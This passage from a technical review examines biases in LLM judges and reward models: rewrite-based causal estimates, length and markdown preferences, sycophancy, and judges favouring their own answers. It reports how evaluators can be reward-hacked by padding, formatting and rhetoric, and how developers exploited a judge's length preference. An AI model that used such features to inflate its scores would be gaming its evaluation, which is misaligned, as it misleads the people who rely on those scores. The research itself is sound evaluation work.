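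The rewriter can also cause a gap between the ATT and ATU. RATE compares text rewritten once with text rewritten twice. Suppose the first pass corrects most typos and the second corrects the rest, so that the second pass adds d points for reasons unrelated to the attribute. For answers that began with the attribute, the twice-rewritten version has it, so RATE overstates the effect by d. For the others, RATE understates the effect by d. If the groups are equally large, these errors cancel in the average treatment effect, but the ATT and ATU differ by 2d even if the attribute changes the judge's score by the same amount for every answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues always exaggerated an attribute first and then rewrote the result to remove it, so such an error would not cancel in their pairs.

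### How language models rewrite in practice

There is evidence against the assumption that errors are the same in both directions. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) asked language models to rewrite texts and measured reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length with fixed formulas. They then calculated how much of the change was unrelated to the request, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Among models given a single attempt, the best, Llama-3.3-70B, had a median of 0.718. Most requests involved three properties at once, which is harder than changing one, and newer models may do better. But telling the model not to change anything else did not solve the problem.

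When Chang and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B to make a text harder to read, it also made the text more formal. Its average error was higher on requests that went against this association, such as harder to read but less formal (0.535 compared with 0.404). If simplifying a text also makes it less formal, the error reverses with the direction of the rewrite, and RATE will count the effect of formality as an effect of complexity. One of the samples that Reber and colleagues published looks like a case of this. When asked to make a text about a football team more complex, GPT-4o changed "made a gift" to "bestowed a philanthropic gift". When asked for less complexity, it wrote "given a donation".

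Other research bears on whether rewriting a text once leaves it in the same state as rewriting it twice. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase their own output 15 times. Each version came to resemble the one two steps earlier, and over the first rounds each new version became easier for the models to predict from the one before. The first and second rewrites therefore differ by more than random error, though Wang and colleagues did not test whether an evaluator would score them differently. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) passed texts along chains of models and found that drift depended on the property, with toxicity pulled more strongly than length towards a fixed level.

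A tester can give both versions the same number of rewriting passes by making each directly from the original. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), each rewriting model produced a stronger and a weaker version of a paper on each of six rhetorical dimensions, such as novelty claims and technical language, always from the same baseline. Most of the results compare a rewritten version with the original paper, so they include any general effect of being rewritten. Subtracting the weaker version's result from the stronger version's would remove the part of that effect they share.

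*Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* (2024) used a related control for comparing groups. A model transformed the texts in one group and rephrased those in the other, so both groups were machine-written. Neither design would detect a rewriter that adds facts when it lengthens a text and drops them when it shortens one, because that error depends on the direction of the rewrite, not the number of rewrites.

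### Checking the rewrites

Reber and colleagues propose comparing the scores of the originals with those of the second rewrites. If only the target attribute changed, undoing the change should restore the original distribution of scores. It did not restore the score of the misspelled film review, which went from −7.6 to −5.6. But the imaginary rewriter that adds and drops facts still passes this check, because it restores every score exactly.

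Researchers can find other failures by reading the rewrites. Reber and colleagues found that when the answer to be rewritten was itself a question, GPT-4o often answered it instead of rewriting it. Another question, about folding clothes, had no sentiment to reverse, and two rewrites turned it into a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". The researchers changed their instructions in response to the first problem and avoided datasets where the attribute was poorly defined.

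Readers can also rate rewrites systematically. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), annotators rated GPT-4o-mini's edits, which were meant to make papers unsound. They judged that 90.2% of the edits did so, 91.3% were plausible, and only 79.4% were minimal, meaning that about a fifth changed more than necessary.

Bharadwaj and colleagues asked people which version they preferred, collecting three votes on each of 100 pairs per attribute. If a rewrite accidentally made an answer clearer, the voters could reward that too, so a disagreement between people and evaluators is harder to attribute to a flawed rewrite. Across five attributes, the evaluators disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Reward models strongly preferred answers with lists but disagreed with people on only about 15% of those pairs, because people usually preferred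 the lists too. However, people may share an evaluator's biases, so agreement doesn't show that a rewrite was sound.

Language models can check far more rewrites than people can. *RewardExplainer* (2026) had GPT-5-mini rate rewrites from 1 to 10. Ordinary rewrites averaged 9.38 when they added an attribute but 7.97 when they removed one. Guiding the edits with evidence raised the average for removals to 9.32. Since RATE puts every answer through one addition and one removal, traces left by a poor removal would tend to shrink its estimates. GPT-4.1-mini gave similar ratings, but two language models may overlook the same unwanted changes.

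Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, let programs do the checking and discard pairs that fail to preserve what they should. They use the remaining pairs to find out which kinds of change in a panel's scores come from surface features, and then give those changes less weight. They compare originals with single rewrites, so an accidental change that slips through counts as part of the surface feature. Their analysis shows what this costs. The error in the estimated pattern of sensitivity is at most

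2(ρ + ε) / λ

where λ is the size of the panel's strongest real response to the surface features, ε is sampling error and ρ covers systematic error and noise in the judges. Collecting more pairs reduces ε but not ρ. Even so, their method improved accuracy by up to 5.3 percentage points over existing ways of combining judges, so imperfect pairs can still be useful.

None of these checks compares a rewrite with a correct version, because there isn't one. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of a rewrite is ultimately subjective. Human rewrites can't serve as the correct version either, because they are also guesses at the unobserved text.

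Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *LIBERTy* by creating artificial texts whose counterfactuals are known by construction. For job applicants, for example, they wrote a causal model in which gender influences education and work experience. GPT-4o then turned each set of values into a personal statement. To obtain the counterfactual, they changed one value, used the causal model to update the values it affects, and had GPT-4o write the statement again with the same template and persona and no randomness.

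Against this reference, effects estimated from single rewrites by another language model had an average error of 0.55, where 0 is perfect. The best alternative, matching each text to similar existing texts with the other value of the attribute, had an error of 0.34. Rewriting had outperformed matching in earlier research that used human-written counterfactuals as the reference. Toker and colleagues suggest that people and language models both make small edits to the original, so comparing them mainly measures how well the model imitates human editing.

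This result does not carry over directly to RATE. In LIBERTy, changing an applicant's gender also changes their education and experience, and the rewriter had to guess how, whereas RATE aims to hold such attributes fixed. Toker and colleagues also did not test double rewriting. A benchmark like LIBERTy that changed only one attribute and had a known, nonzero effect would test RATE harder than the film reviews did.

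Even a careful check covers only the properties that somebody thought to examine. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) makes the general point that the rest of a text can only be approximated, not measured directly, and that anything the approximation omits can bias the estimate. A tester who uses RATE therefore has to assume that the rewriter makes no unnoticed changes that differ between the two directions. If the rewriter also makes answers sound more confident when it lengthens them, and the judge scores confident answers higher, the result will look like length bias.

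## Do evaluators favour longer and more formatted answers?

Early studies suggested that length and polish could outweigh accuracy. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models rate deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Testers first corrected for the effect of length statistically, and later rewrote answers to isolate it.

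### Correcting for length by regression

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions. An LLM judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compares each model's answers with those of a baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo, and the model's score is its win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that asking a model to be more concise or more detailed can change its score substantially. GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when asked to be concise, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

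To correct for this, they fitted a formula to the judge's verdicts:

P(m beats b) = σ(θₘ − θ_b + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ)

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The θ terms represent the general strength of the model m and the baseline b. ΔL is the difference in length between their answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and tanh limits the effect of very large differences. The last term accounts for instructions that are harder for one model than another. Setting the length term to zero in the fitted formula gives an estimate of the win rate if both answers had the same length.

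After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the same requests. An older version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and moved up 20 places.

Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models, adopted a similar correction. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four features to the Bradley–Terry formula that ranks the models: length, headers, bold text and lists. Each feature enters as a relative difference, for example

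(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Twenty extra tokens (words or parts of words) therefore count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02). With this correction, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because answers with lists tend to be longer.

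Both corrections estimate the effect of length without editing any answers. The answers they compare also differ in other ways, so the length term includes the effect of whatever tends to accompany length. For the imaginary judge that scores only completeness, a regression on length alone would deduct points from models that write complete answers, even though padding those answers would not change their scores. LMSYS acknowledged that its analysis was observational and could miss this kind of link between length and quality. Arena, which now runs the leaderboard, repeated the warning when it added a control for sentiment.

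Dubois and colleagues demonstrated an extreme version of the problem by cutting most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The uncorrected win rate was 3.7%. A regression without safeguards attributed the losses to the answers' short length and raised the win rate to 25.9%. Adding a penalty on large length coefficients lowered it only to 12.2%.

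Regression needs no rewriter, so it avoids a rewriter's errors, and it uses answers as models wrote them. That may be enough to discourage models from climbing a leaderboard by writing more. But regression is a weaker measure of bias than a controlled edit, and length effects were smaller with RATE's double rewrites than in a naive comparison.

### Padding, truncation and formatting

*Judging the Judges* tested five judges on edited texts between April and June 2025. The padding test used 50 answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash had expanded from an average of 64 words to 178, with instructions to add no new facts. The test for lost content used 25 complete answers of about 485 words, each cut at a sentence boundary to roughly 40% of its length. The formatting test presented the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the simple markup that chatbots use for headings, lists and bold text, with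 each pair shown in both orders.

In the table, a preference score is the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted version minus the share for the other version. Zero means no overall preference, and +1 means the judge always chose the longer or formatted version.

| Judge | Longer version of padded pairs | Complete answer chosen over truncated one | Markdown over prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 88% | +0.40 |
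| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% | +0.68 |

Choosing complete answers over truncated ones does not by itself show that a judge recognises content, because a judge that simply preferred length would make the same choice. In the padded pairs, GPT-4o and Claude did not favour the longer answers, so their preference for complete answers was probably a response to content. For Llama and the two Gemini models, either length or content could explain the preference.

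The padding scores are rough. With only 50 pairs, Claude's score of −0.12 could easily arise by chance, so there is little evidence that it penalised padding. In 16 pairs, the version meant to be padded was shorter than the original. The scores also depended on the prompt. When the judges had to reason step by step and fill in a scoring rubric, Claude's score rose to +0.14 and GPT-4o's to +0.28.

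The preference for markdown was much stronger, although it varied by subject. Claude chose markdown every time for mathematics and factual questions but showed no preference in creative writing, where GPT-4o preferred prose (−0.45). Headings and lists may make a technical answer easier to read, so the preference could be partly justified. To check this, two people, one of them the study's author, chose between the two versions in 30 pairs. They picked markdown 57% of the time, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83% for Claude and 53% for GPT-4o. The two people agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, hardly more than chance, which suggests that the format made little difference to them.

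### Reward models that penalise length

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (*One Bias After Another*, 2026) tested four recent reward models and an older one based on DeBERTa, a small language model. For each of a set of school mathematics problems, they collected a correct answer of about 171 words and an incorrect one of about 184. They then had Llama-3.1-8B lengthen the correct answer to about 477 words on average. A reward model unaffected by verbosity should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is the original or the longer version.

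| Reward model | Concise correct answer preferred | Verbose correct answer preferred | Verbose, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa could not tell correct answers from incorrect ones of similar length, and it seemed to do well with verbose answers because it preferred longer ones. The newer models instead penalised longer answers. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers curating the training data to remove the old preference for verbosity, and they may have overcorrected. Some of the penalty could also be deserved if the small model that wrote the verbose versions made them confusing.

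The correction in the last column works inside the reward model. Before the model computes a score, it represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged h over verbose correct answers, subtracted the average over concise ones, and scaled the difference to length one. This gave a direction p that roughly represents verbosity. They then removed the part of h that lies along p:

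h′ = h − (p · h) p

The model computes its score from h′ instead of h. This helps only to the extent that a single direction can represent the bias. It mostly helped with length bias, although the improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B was too small to rule out chance.

The correction also reduced the bias towards confident wording. Without it, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of a correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. With it, the average penalty for each model was between −3.6 and +1.8 points. The correction only partly reduced the bias towards options in certain positions in a question's list of choices. DeBERTa, which strongly favoured the last option, improved greatly, but the correction made no difference to Skywork-Llama-8B's multiple-choice results.

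Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, was harder to correct. Fein and colleagues used only questions that a reward model had answered correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favoured the wrong suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce this without side effects, such as making the models agree less with users who were right.

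They also class sensitivity to model-specific style as resistant. To measure it, they calculated how much more likely a text was under one language model than under a panel of others, then correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. These are associations in existing answers, so differences in quality could contribute to them.

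The corrections did little harm on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, where the length correction lowered average accuracy from 70.1% to 69.3%. Each reward model also chose the best of 64 unedited answers to mathematics problems. Removing the length direction raised average accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%. The correlation between reward and length within a problem was already weak, averaging 0.076 in absolute value. A bias that lowers a model's score by 25 points on deliberately lengthened answers can therefore have little influence on ordinary ones.

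### LLM judges and typed decision models

Lukassen and colleagues reran CALM's tests in October 2026 and found a similar reversal in LLM judges. They also tested eight *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. The table shows the share of verdicts that favoured the better answer.

| Evaluator | No padding | Worse answer padded | Better answer padded |
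|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 72% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 98% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 98% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96% | 97% | 85% |
| Jev 1.13 (typed decision model) | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Clef Flash (typed decision model) | 92% | 86% | 97% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding wherever it appeared, while GPT-4o's verdicts barely changed. The judges from 2026, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B, penalised padding despite an instruction in their prompt not to let length influence the verdict.

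It is less certain how many of these changed verdicts were mistakes, because Lukassen and colleagues did not have people rate the padded pairs. Padding, like an emotional rewrite, can make an answer less clear, so a reader might reasonably come to prefer the other one.

The median cost of typed decision models was one thirty-seventh that of the 2026 LLM judges, but they were more biased overall. Lukassen and colleagues counted a bias when an irrelevant change clearly altered more than 5 verdicts in 100 beyond chance. By this standard, each of the eight typed decision models was biased in three to eight of twelve tests. All eight were biased by the order of the answers, unlike the newer LLM judges, but only three showed a bias when the better answer was padded.

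Adapting a judge can weaken one bias while strengthening another. Two of the typed decision models, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are built on Qwen3.8-27B, so they can be compared with the original. Padding the better answer changed 10 more verdicts per 100 than expected by chance for Qwen, but only 2 and 6 more for the derived models. Falsely claiming that most people preferred the worse answer changed 6 more for Qwen, but 26 and 27 more for the derived models.

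Padding can also change the probability a typed decision model gives to an answer without changing its verdict. It lowered Jev's probability for the better answer by 0.16 on average, although the share of verdicts for that answer fell by only about 9 percentage points. This matters if a developer uses the probability as a reward in training. CALM has no test for formatting, so the comparison does not show whether the strong preference for markdown in 2025 has also weakened or reversed.

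### Longer answers without added padding

Current evaluators often still score longer answers higher when nobody has padded them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers from November 2026, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better on one set of questions, after controlling for the question, the judge and the model that wrote the answer. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) likewise found that, on research questions, Gemma and Qwen judges strongly preferred longer answers, while a Skywork reward model hardly did.

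*MeditronFO* (2026) found only a weak association between length and preference. It compared answers from two medical models, and relative length had correlations of 0.13 and 0.14 with the preferences of two recent judges, accounting for about 2% of the variation. Length could still change a conclusion. One model with extra medical training beat its original version in 59.0% of all comparisons but in only 45.5% of those with answers of similar length. The questions in that smaller group may also have differed in other ways.

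*DeepRepoQA* (2026) provides a more useful comparison because people and LLM judges scored the same answers about computer code. The gap between their scores correlated only weakly with answer length (0.179). If longer answers contained more of what both groups valued, both scores would rise and the effect would largely cancel out of the gap. The remaining correlation could reflect a small extra preference for length among the LLM judges, but that preference did not grow steadily with length. The judges were stricter than people at every length, and the gap was smallest for medium-length answers.

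These results do not contradict the padding tests. A judge that penalises obvious repetition can still give a higher score to an answer that is longer because it covers more. It could also reward plausible detail that the user does not need, but CALM would not detect this because its padding is redundant by design.

### When human votes are the standard

People's votes show some of the same patterns. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes between answers of different lengths. Lists and bold text had larger coefficients than length, unlike in the LMSYS analysis two years earlier. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) found that, in about 137,000 French votes, bold text and a varied vocabulary had the most stable associations with winning. But chosen answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones in the preference data that *Preference learning in shades of gray*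 (2026) analysed, averaging 956 characters compared with 940.

Human votes on unedited answers, like models' judgments, can't show whether longer answers win because of their length or their substance. *JudgmentBench* (2026) tried to separate the two by regenerating outputs so that the shorter answer in each pair became the longer one, then asking the same people to judge the pair again. The researchers concluded that this did not work, because a longer output may contain more useful analysis and regeneration may change its quality in other ways.

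AlpacaEval originally did not correct for length because human raters had shown similar biases in its data. This let developers exploit the judge's preference for length in ways that probably would not have worked on people. Dubois and colleagues later validated their length correction by showing that it raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98, though chance could explain a gain of that size (p = 0.07). If the gain is real, it suggests that the judge had favoured length more than Chatbot Arena's voters did. The corrected score may still favour length, because the voters' ranking was itself sensitive to it.

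Developers can also train models directly for what voters like. In April 2025, the leaderboard's operators described an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They said Meta should have made this clearer, and they changed their policies.

A leaderboard that reports results with and without style control shows readers how much the ratings depend on whether style counts. In *RSI Arena*, controlling for style narrowed the spread between ten models from 365 rating points to 208. Someone choosing a chatbot for pleasant conversation might prefer the original ranking, since layout is part of what they want. A person who needs a model to write code has more reason to use the style-controlled ranking, provided the correction has not also removed credit for more complete answers.

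## Do evaluators favour their own outputs once quality is held equal?

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-4 favoured its own answers because they were its own or because they were good. Researchers have since found several ways to hold quality equal, and how much self-preference they measure depends heavily on which one they use.

### Answers with a key

On some tasks, an answer key can settle which of two answers is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice factual questions (MMLU) and short programs (MBPP+). Eleven models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families each compared their own answers with those of seven other models, with each pair shown in both orders.

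The key separates deserved from undeserved self-preference. Self-preference is deserved when the judge picks its own answer and that answer is correct. It is undeserved when the judge picks its own wrong answer over a correct one. Chen, Wei and colleagues measured both on questions where exactly one of the two answers was correct:

deserved share = (own answer picked and correct) / (own answer picked)

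undeserved rate = (own answer picked but wrong) / (own answer wrong)

Models that solved more problems also picked their own answers more often, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82 on the three tasks. When Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer on MATH500, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time. The researchers concluded that strong models favour themselves mostly because their answers are better. But when Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and the other model was right, it picked its own answer 86% of the time.

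We would expect both figures from a judge that votes for itself almost regardless of whether its answer is correct. If a model is right on 95 of 100 such questions and always votes for itself, its deserved share is 95% and its undeserved rate is 100%. A high deserved share is therefore good evidence that a model can do mathematics, but weak evidence that it judges its own work fairly.

The 86% does not establish favouritism either, because the answer key controls for correctness but not for whether the judge understood the question. A judge that misunderstood a problem when solving it will probably misunderstand it again when grading, and may then prefer any answer with the same mistake, whoever wrote it.

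### Other models as the standard

For tasks without an answer key, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, took the majority verdict of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as the gold label. Their DBG score is the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge:

DBG = E[σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

Here δ is the quality gap between the judge's answer and its rival's, b is the judge's bias towards its own answer, and σ turns each sum into a probability of winning. In practice, the score is the win rate of the judge's answers under its own verdicts minus their win rate under the gold labels.

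Subtracting the gold win rate from the judge's can reverse a conclusion about self-preference. Qwen2.5-72B slightly underrated its own answers against Llama-3.1-70B's, giving them a win rate of 52.3% when the gold win rate was 54.5%. Comparing only the two models' judgments would have suggested self-preference, because Llama gave Qwen's answers a win rate of 50.0%.

Among Qwen2.5 models, the DBG score fell from 41.7% for the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, to 2.1% for the one with 14 billion. Chen, Wang and colleagues concluded that larger models have less self-preference. That seems to contradict the answer-key study, in which stronger models were more likely to pick their own wrong answers. A formula from Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, helps to explain the conflict:

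bias = (share of own answers that are worse × rate of voting for them) − (share that are better × rate of voting against them)

Suppose a weak model writes the better answer in 10% of comparisons and judges by tossing a coin. Its measured bias is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = +0.40. A strong model that writes the better answer in 90% of comparisons and always votes for itself scores 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0 = +0.10. The weak model looks four times as biased, although it has no preference for its own answers.

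The gold labels are also imperfect, agreeing with human verdicts on 74% of 100 pairs. And if a judge favours a feature that the three gold models do not, and its own answers happen to have that feature, the DBG score will count this as self-preference.

### Regression on human scores

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings to adjust for quality. Nine models answered 596 prompts, and three trained raters scored every answer on six dimensions, such as completeness and factual correctness. The same nine models then scored all the answers. The researchers fitted this equation to the results:

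judge's score = α + δⱼ + βⱼ · S + γⱼ · [own answer] + λ · [same family] + η + ε

S is the average human score, and βⱼ is how strongly judge j's scores follow it. The term δⱼ allows for a judge that is generally lenient or strict, η for differences between the six dimensions, and ε for random error. Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise.

The self term γⱼ is how many more points a judge gives its own answer than an answer from an unrelated model that people rated equally highly. The family term λ is the same bonus for answers by other models in the judge's family. In an example from the paper, βⱼ is 0.8 and γⱼ is 0.25, with the other terms set to zero. If people give two answers 0.5 each, the judge gives its own answer 0.65 and the other 0.40.

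With quality held equal, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own outputs. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own outputs too low, mainly on faithfulness to the source text. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, but the Llama and Mistral judges did not. A typical effect was only about 0.02 points, but the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about the same size, so a bias that small could decide which of them ranks higher.

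The adjustment relies on the human scores to measure quality, so if a judge notices a real strength in its own answers that the raters miss, the self term includes the effect of that strength. Spiliopoulou and colleagues also assume that people and judges otherwise have the same preferences, for example about style. They checked this for length by adding a term for it, which left the estimates almost unchanged. Replacing the human scores with scores from models in other families also gave similar results.

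*CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, used a regression without human scores that adjusted for each judge's strictness and each answering model's failure rate. After this adjustment, judges were modestly less likely to call an answer from their own model family unacceptable. The regression adjusts for differences in the models' average quality, but not for differences in the quality of individual answers.

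### Pairs with equal scores

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) selected answers that were about equally good instead of adjusting for quality afterwards. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each answer out of ten. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25.

Each of the twenty models then judged pairs that contained one of its own answers, in both orders. The researchers recorded the share ρ of pairs in which it picked its own answer both times. As a baseline, they had it judge equal pairs by two other models, with one answer arbitrarily named as the target, and recorded how often it picked the target both times. The self-preference score is

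β = ρ − ρ(baseline)

| Judge | Picks own answer | Baseline | Self-preference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.566 | 0.341 | +0.226 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 0.373 | 0.337 | +0.035 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.007 | 0.007 | −0.001 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.119 | 0.271 | −0.151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 |

Eight of the twenty judges favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three scored close to zero. One of these three, Llama-3.2-3B, almost never gave the same verdict in both answer orders and picked the better answer in only 51% of pairs with a large quality gap, so its score is not a sign of fairness. Thirteen judges picked the better answer in at least 80% of those pairs. Of these thirteen, six favoured themselves, four favoured others, and three had no large preference either way.

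The baseline does not remove a judge's general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. By their definition, each outside pair enters the baseline twice, once with each answer as the target, so the baseline is half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent. A judge that always prefers bullet lists and is the only model that uses them would pick its own answer every time and score at least +0.5, even if it would have liked the same list just as much from another author.

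The match in quality is also rough. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, more than twice the gap allowed between paired answers. Such errors don't necessarily cancel out. If a strong and a weak model receive the same noisy score, the strong model's answer is probably better, so a strong judge may seem to favour itself when it has correctly chosen the better answer. This problem can't explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote high-scoring answers, so often preferred those of other models.

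### Swapping one wrong answer for another

Roytburg and colleagues asked whether a judge that prefers its own wrong answer would prefer another model's wrong answer just as much.

Suppose a judge answers 12 to a problem whose solution is 15, while a reference model answers 15. The judge compares the two answers in both orders, and the researchers record the average probability that it votes for its own. They then replace the judge's answer with a third model's wrong answer to the same problem and record the average probability that the judge votes for that answer. The two comparisons are equally hard in the sense that the judge failed the problem, but the second contains nothing the judge wrote.

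For question x, the difference is

Δs(x) = s(x, own, R) − s(x, substitute, R)

where R is the reference answer and s is the probability that the judge votes for the other answer over R. If several models got the question wrong, the researchers average over these substitutes. The average of Δs over all such questions is the measure of self-preference. On tasks without a key, "wrong" means that the gold label favours the reference answer.

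They applied this control to four earlier studies, including both Chen studies and Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), which reported that GPT models favour their own news summaries. The table shows some contrasting results. The probabilities for substitutes follow from the other two columns.

| Judge and task | Vote for own worse answer | Vote for substitute | Difference | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
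| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 | 20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH500 | 30.6% | 35.7% | −5.1 | 144 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 | 58 |
| Gemma-2-9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 | 324 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, AlpacaEval | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 | 1,476 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSum) | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 | 104 |

Under earlier methods, the whole first column would have counted as self-preference. Across 37,448 pairs, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured this way exceeded the control. Roytburg and colleagues attribute the other 89.6% to the judges' uncertainty on questions they had failed themselves.

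Qwen2.5-0.5B, the model with the DBG score of 41.7%, chose the worse answer half the time, whether that answer was its own or another model's, so it was in effect choosing at random.

### Are two wrong answers equally wrong?

The control works only if the substitute is as good as the answer it replaces, but the matching ensures only that both are worse than the reference. One wrong solution may contain a single slip in the last line, while another is nonsense. If the judge's own errors are harder to spot than the substitute's, the judge will vote for its own answer more often even if it doesn't favour itself.

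This matters most for the strongest judges. Most of the models available as substitutes for Qwen2.5-72B are weaker, and their wrong answers may be more obviously wrong, which could explain part of Qwen2.5-72B's 20-point difference on MATH500.

Two wrong answers can also be wrong in different ways. Suppose a judge mistakes C for the correct answer to a multiple-choice question when the correct answer is B. It will vote for its own answer, C, over the reference. If the substitute answer is D, the judge has no reason to favour it. The difference in votes would then reflect the judge's error about C, which would also lead it to favour C in another author's answer.

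Roytburg and colleagues tested both possibilities. In one check, they kept only the two substitute models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. In the other, they kept only substitutes that gave the same wrong final answer as the judge, so only the reasoning and wording differed. The figures below are average differences in percentage points across mathematics, facts and code, with standard errors in brackets.

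| Judge | All substitutes | Similar accuracy | Same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | +12.8 (1.7) | +7.9 (3.8) | +7.9 (2.5) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +11.6 (1.7) | +3.9 (3.9) | +11.8 (2.4) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +4.4 (1.8) | +2.1 (3.2) | +13.5 (2.3) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −5.2 (1.4) | −6.1 (1.0) | −4.8 (2.1) |

The researchers considered these results consistent with their main ones, but for the three large judges the results depend on which substitutes are used. When the substitutes are about as accurate as the judge, the effect shrinks for all three, and only Qwen2.5-72B's is still about twice its standard error. When the substitutes give the same wrong answer as the judge, all three clearly prefer their own version, which is the study's best evidence that some self-preference is real. Neither check uses substitutes that meet both conditions, so a strong judge may still have explained its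 wrong answer more persuasively than a weaker model did.

Open-ended tasks have no final answer by which to match outputs for quality. On news summaries, the substitutes for GPT-4's own outputs came from Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B. All the summaries had lost to a reference, but some may have lost narrowly and others badly. GPT-4 preferred the substitutes, perhaps only because newer models had written better summaries. This result does not rule out a smaller preference for its own.

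Substitutes from the judge's own model family could have the opposite effect and hide a preference. If a Qwen judge gives its own wrong answers a 20-point bonus and those of another Qwen model a 15-point bonus, the measured difference is only 5 points. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without substitutes from the judge's family, and the average difference changed by only about 0.3 points. Family bias is therefore unlikely to hide a large effect on average. The check can't rule out a preference shared more widely, since models from different companies may learn similar habits from similar training data.

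### Where an effect remains

About half of the combinations of judge and task still showed a statistically significant preference after the control. These were the results by task.

| Task | Judges with a significant preference |
|---|---|
| Translation and truthfulness | All three on both tasks |
| AlpacaEval | Five of eight, but not the three smallest Qwen2.5 models |
| MMLU | Seven of eleven, including all five Qwen2.5 models |
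| MBPP+ (code) | Seven of eleven, with differences of 1.0 to 10.3 points |
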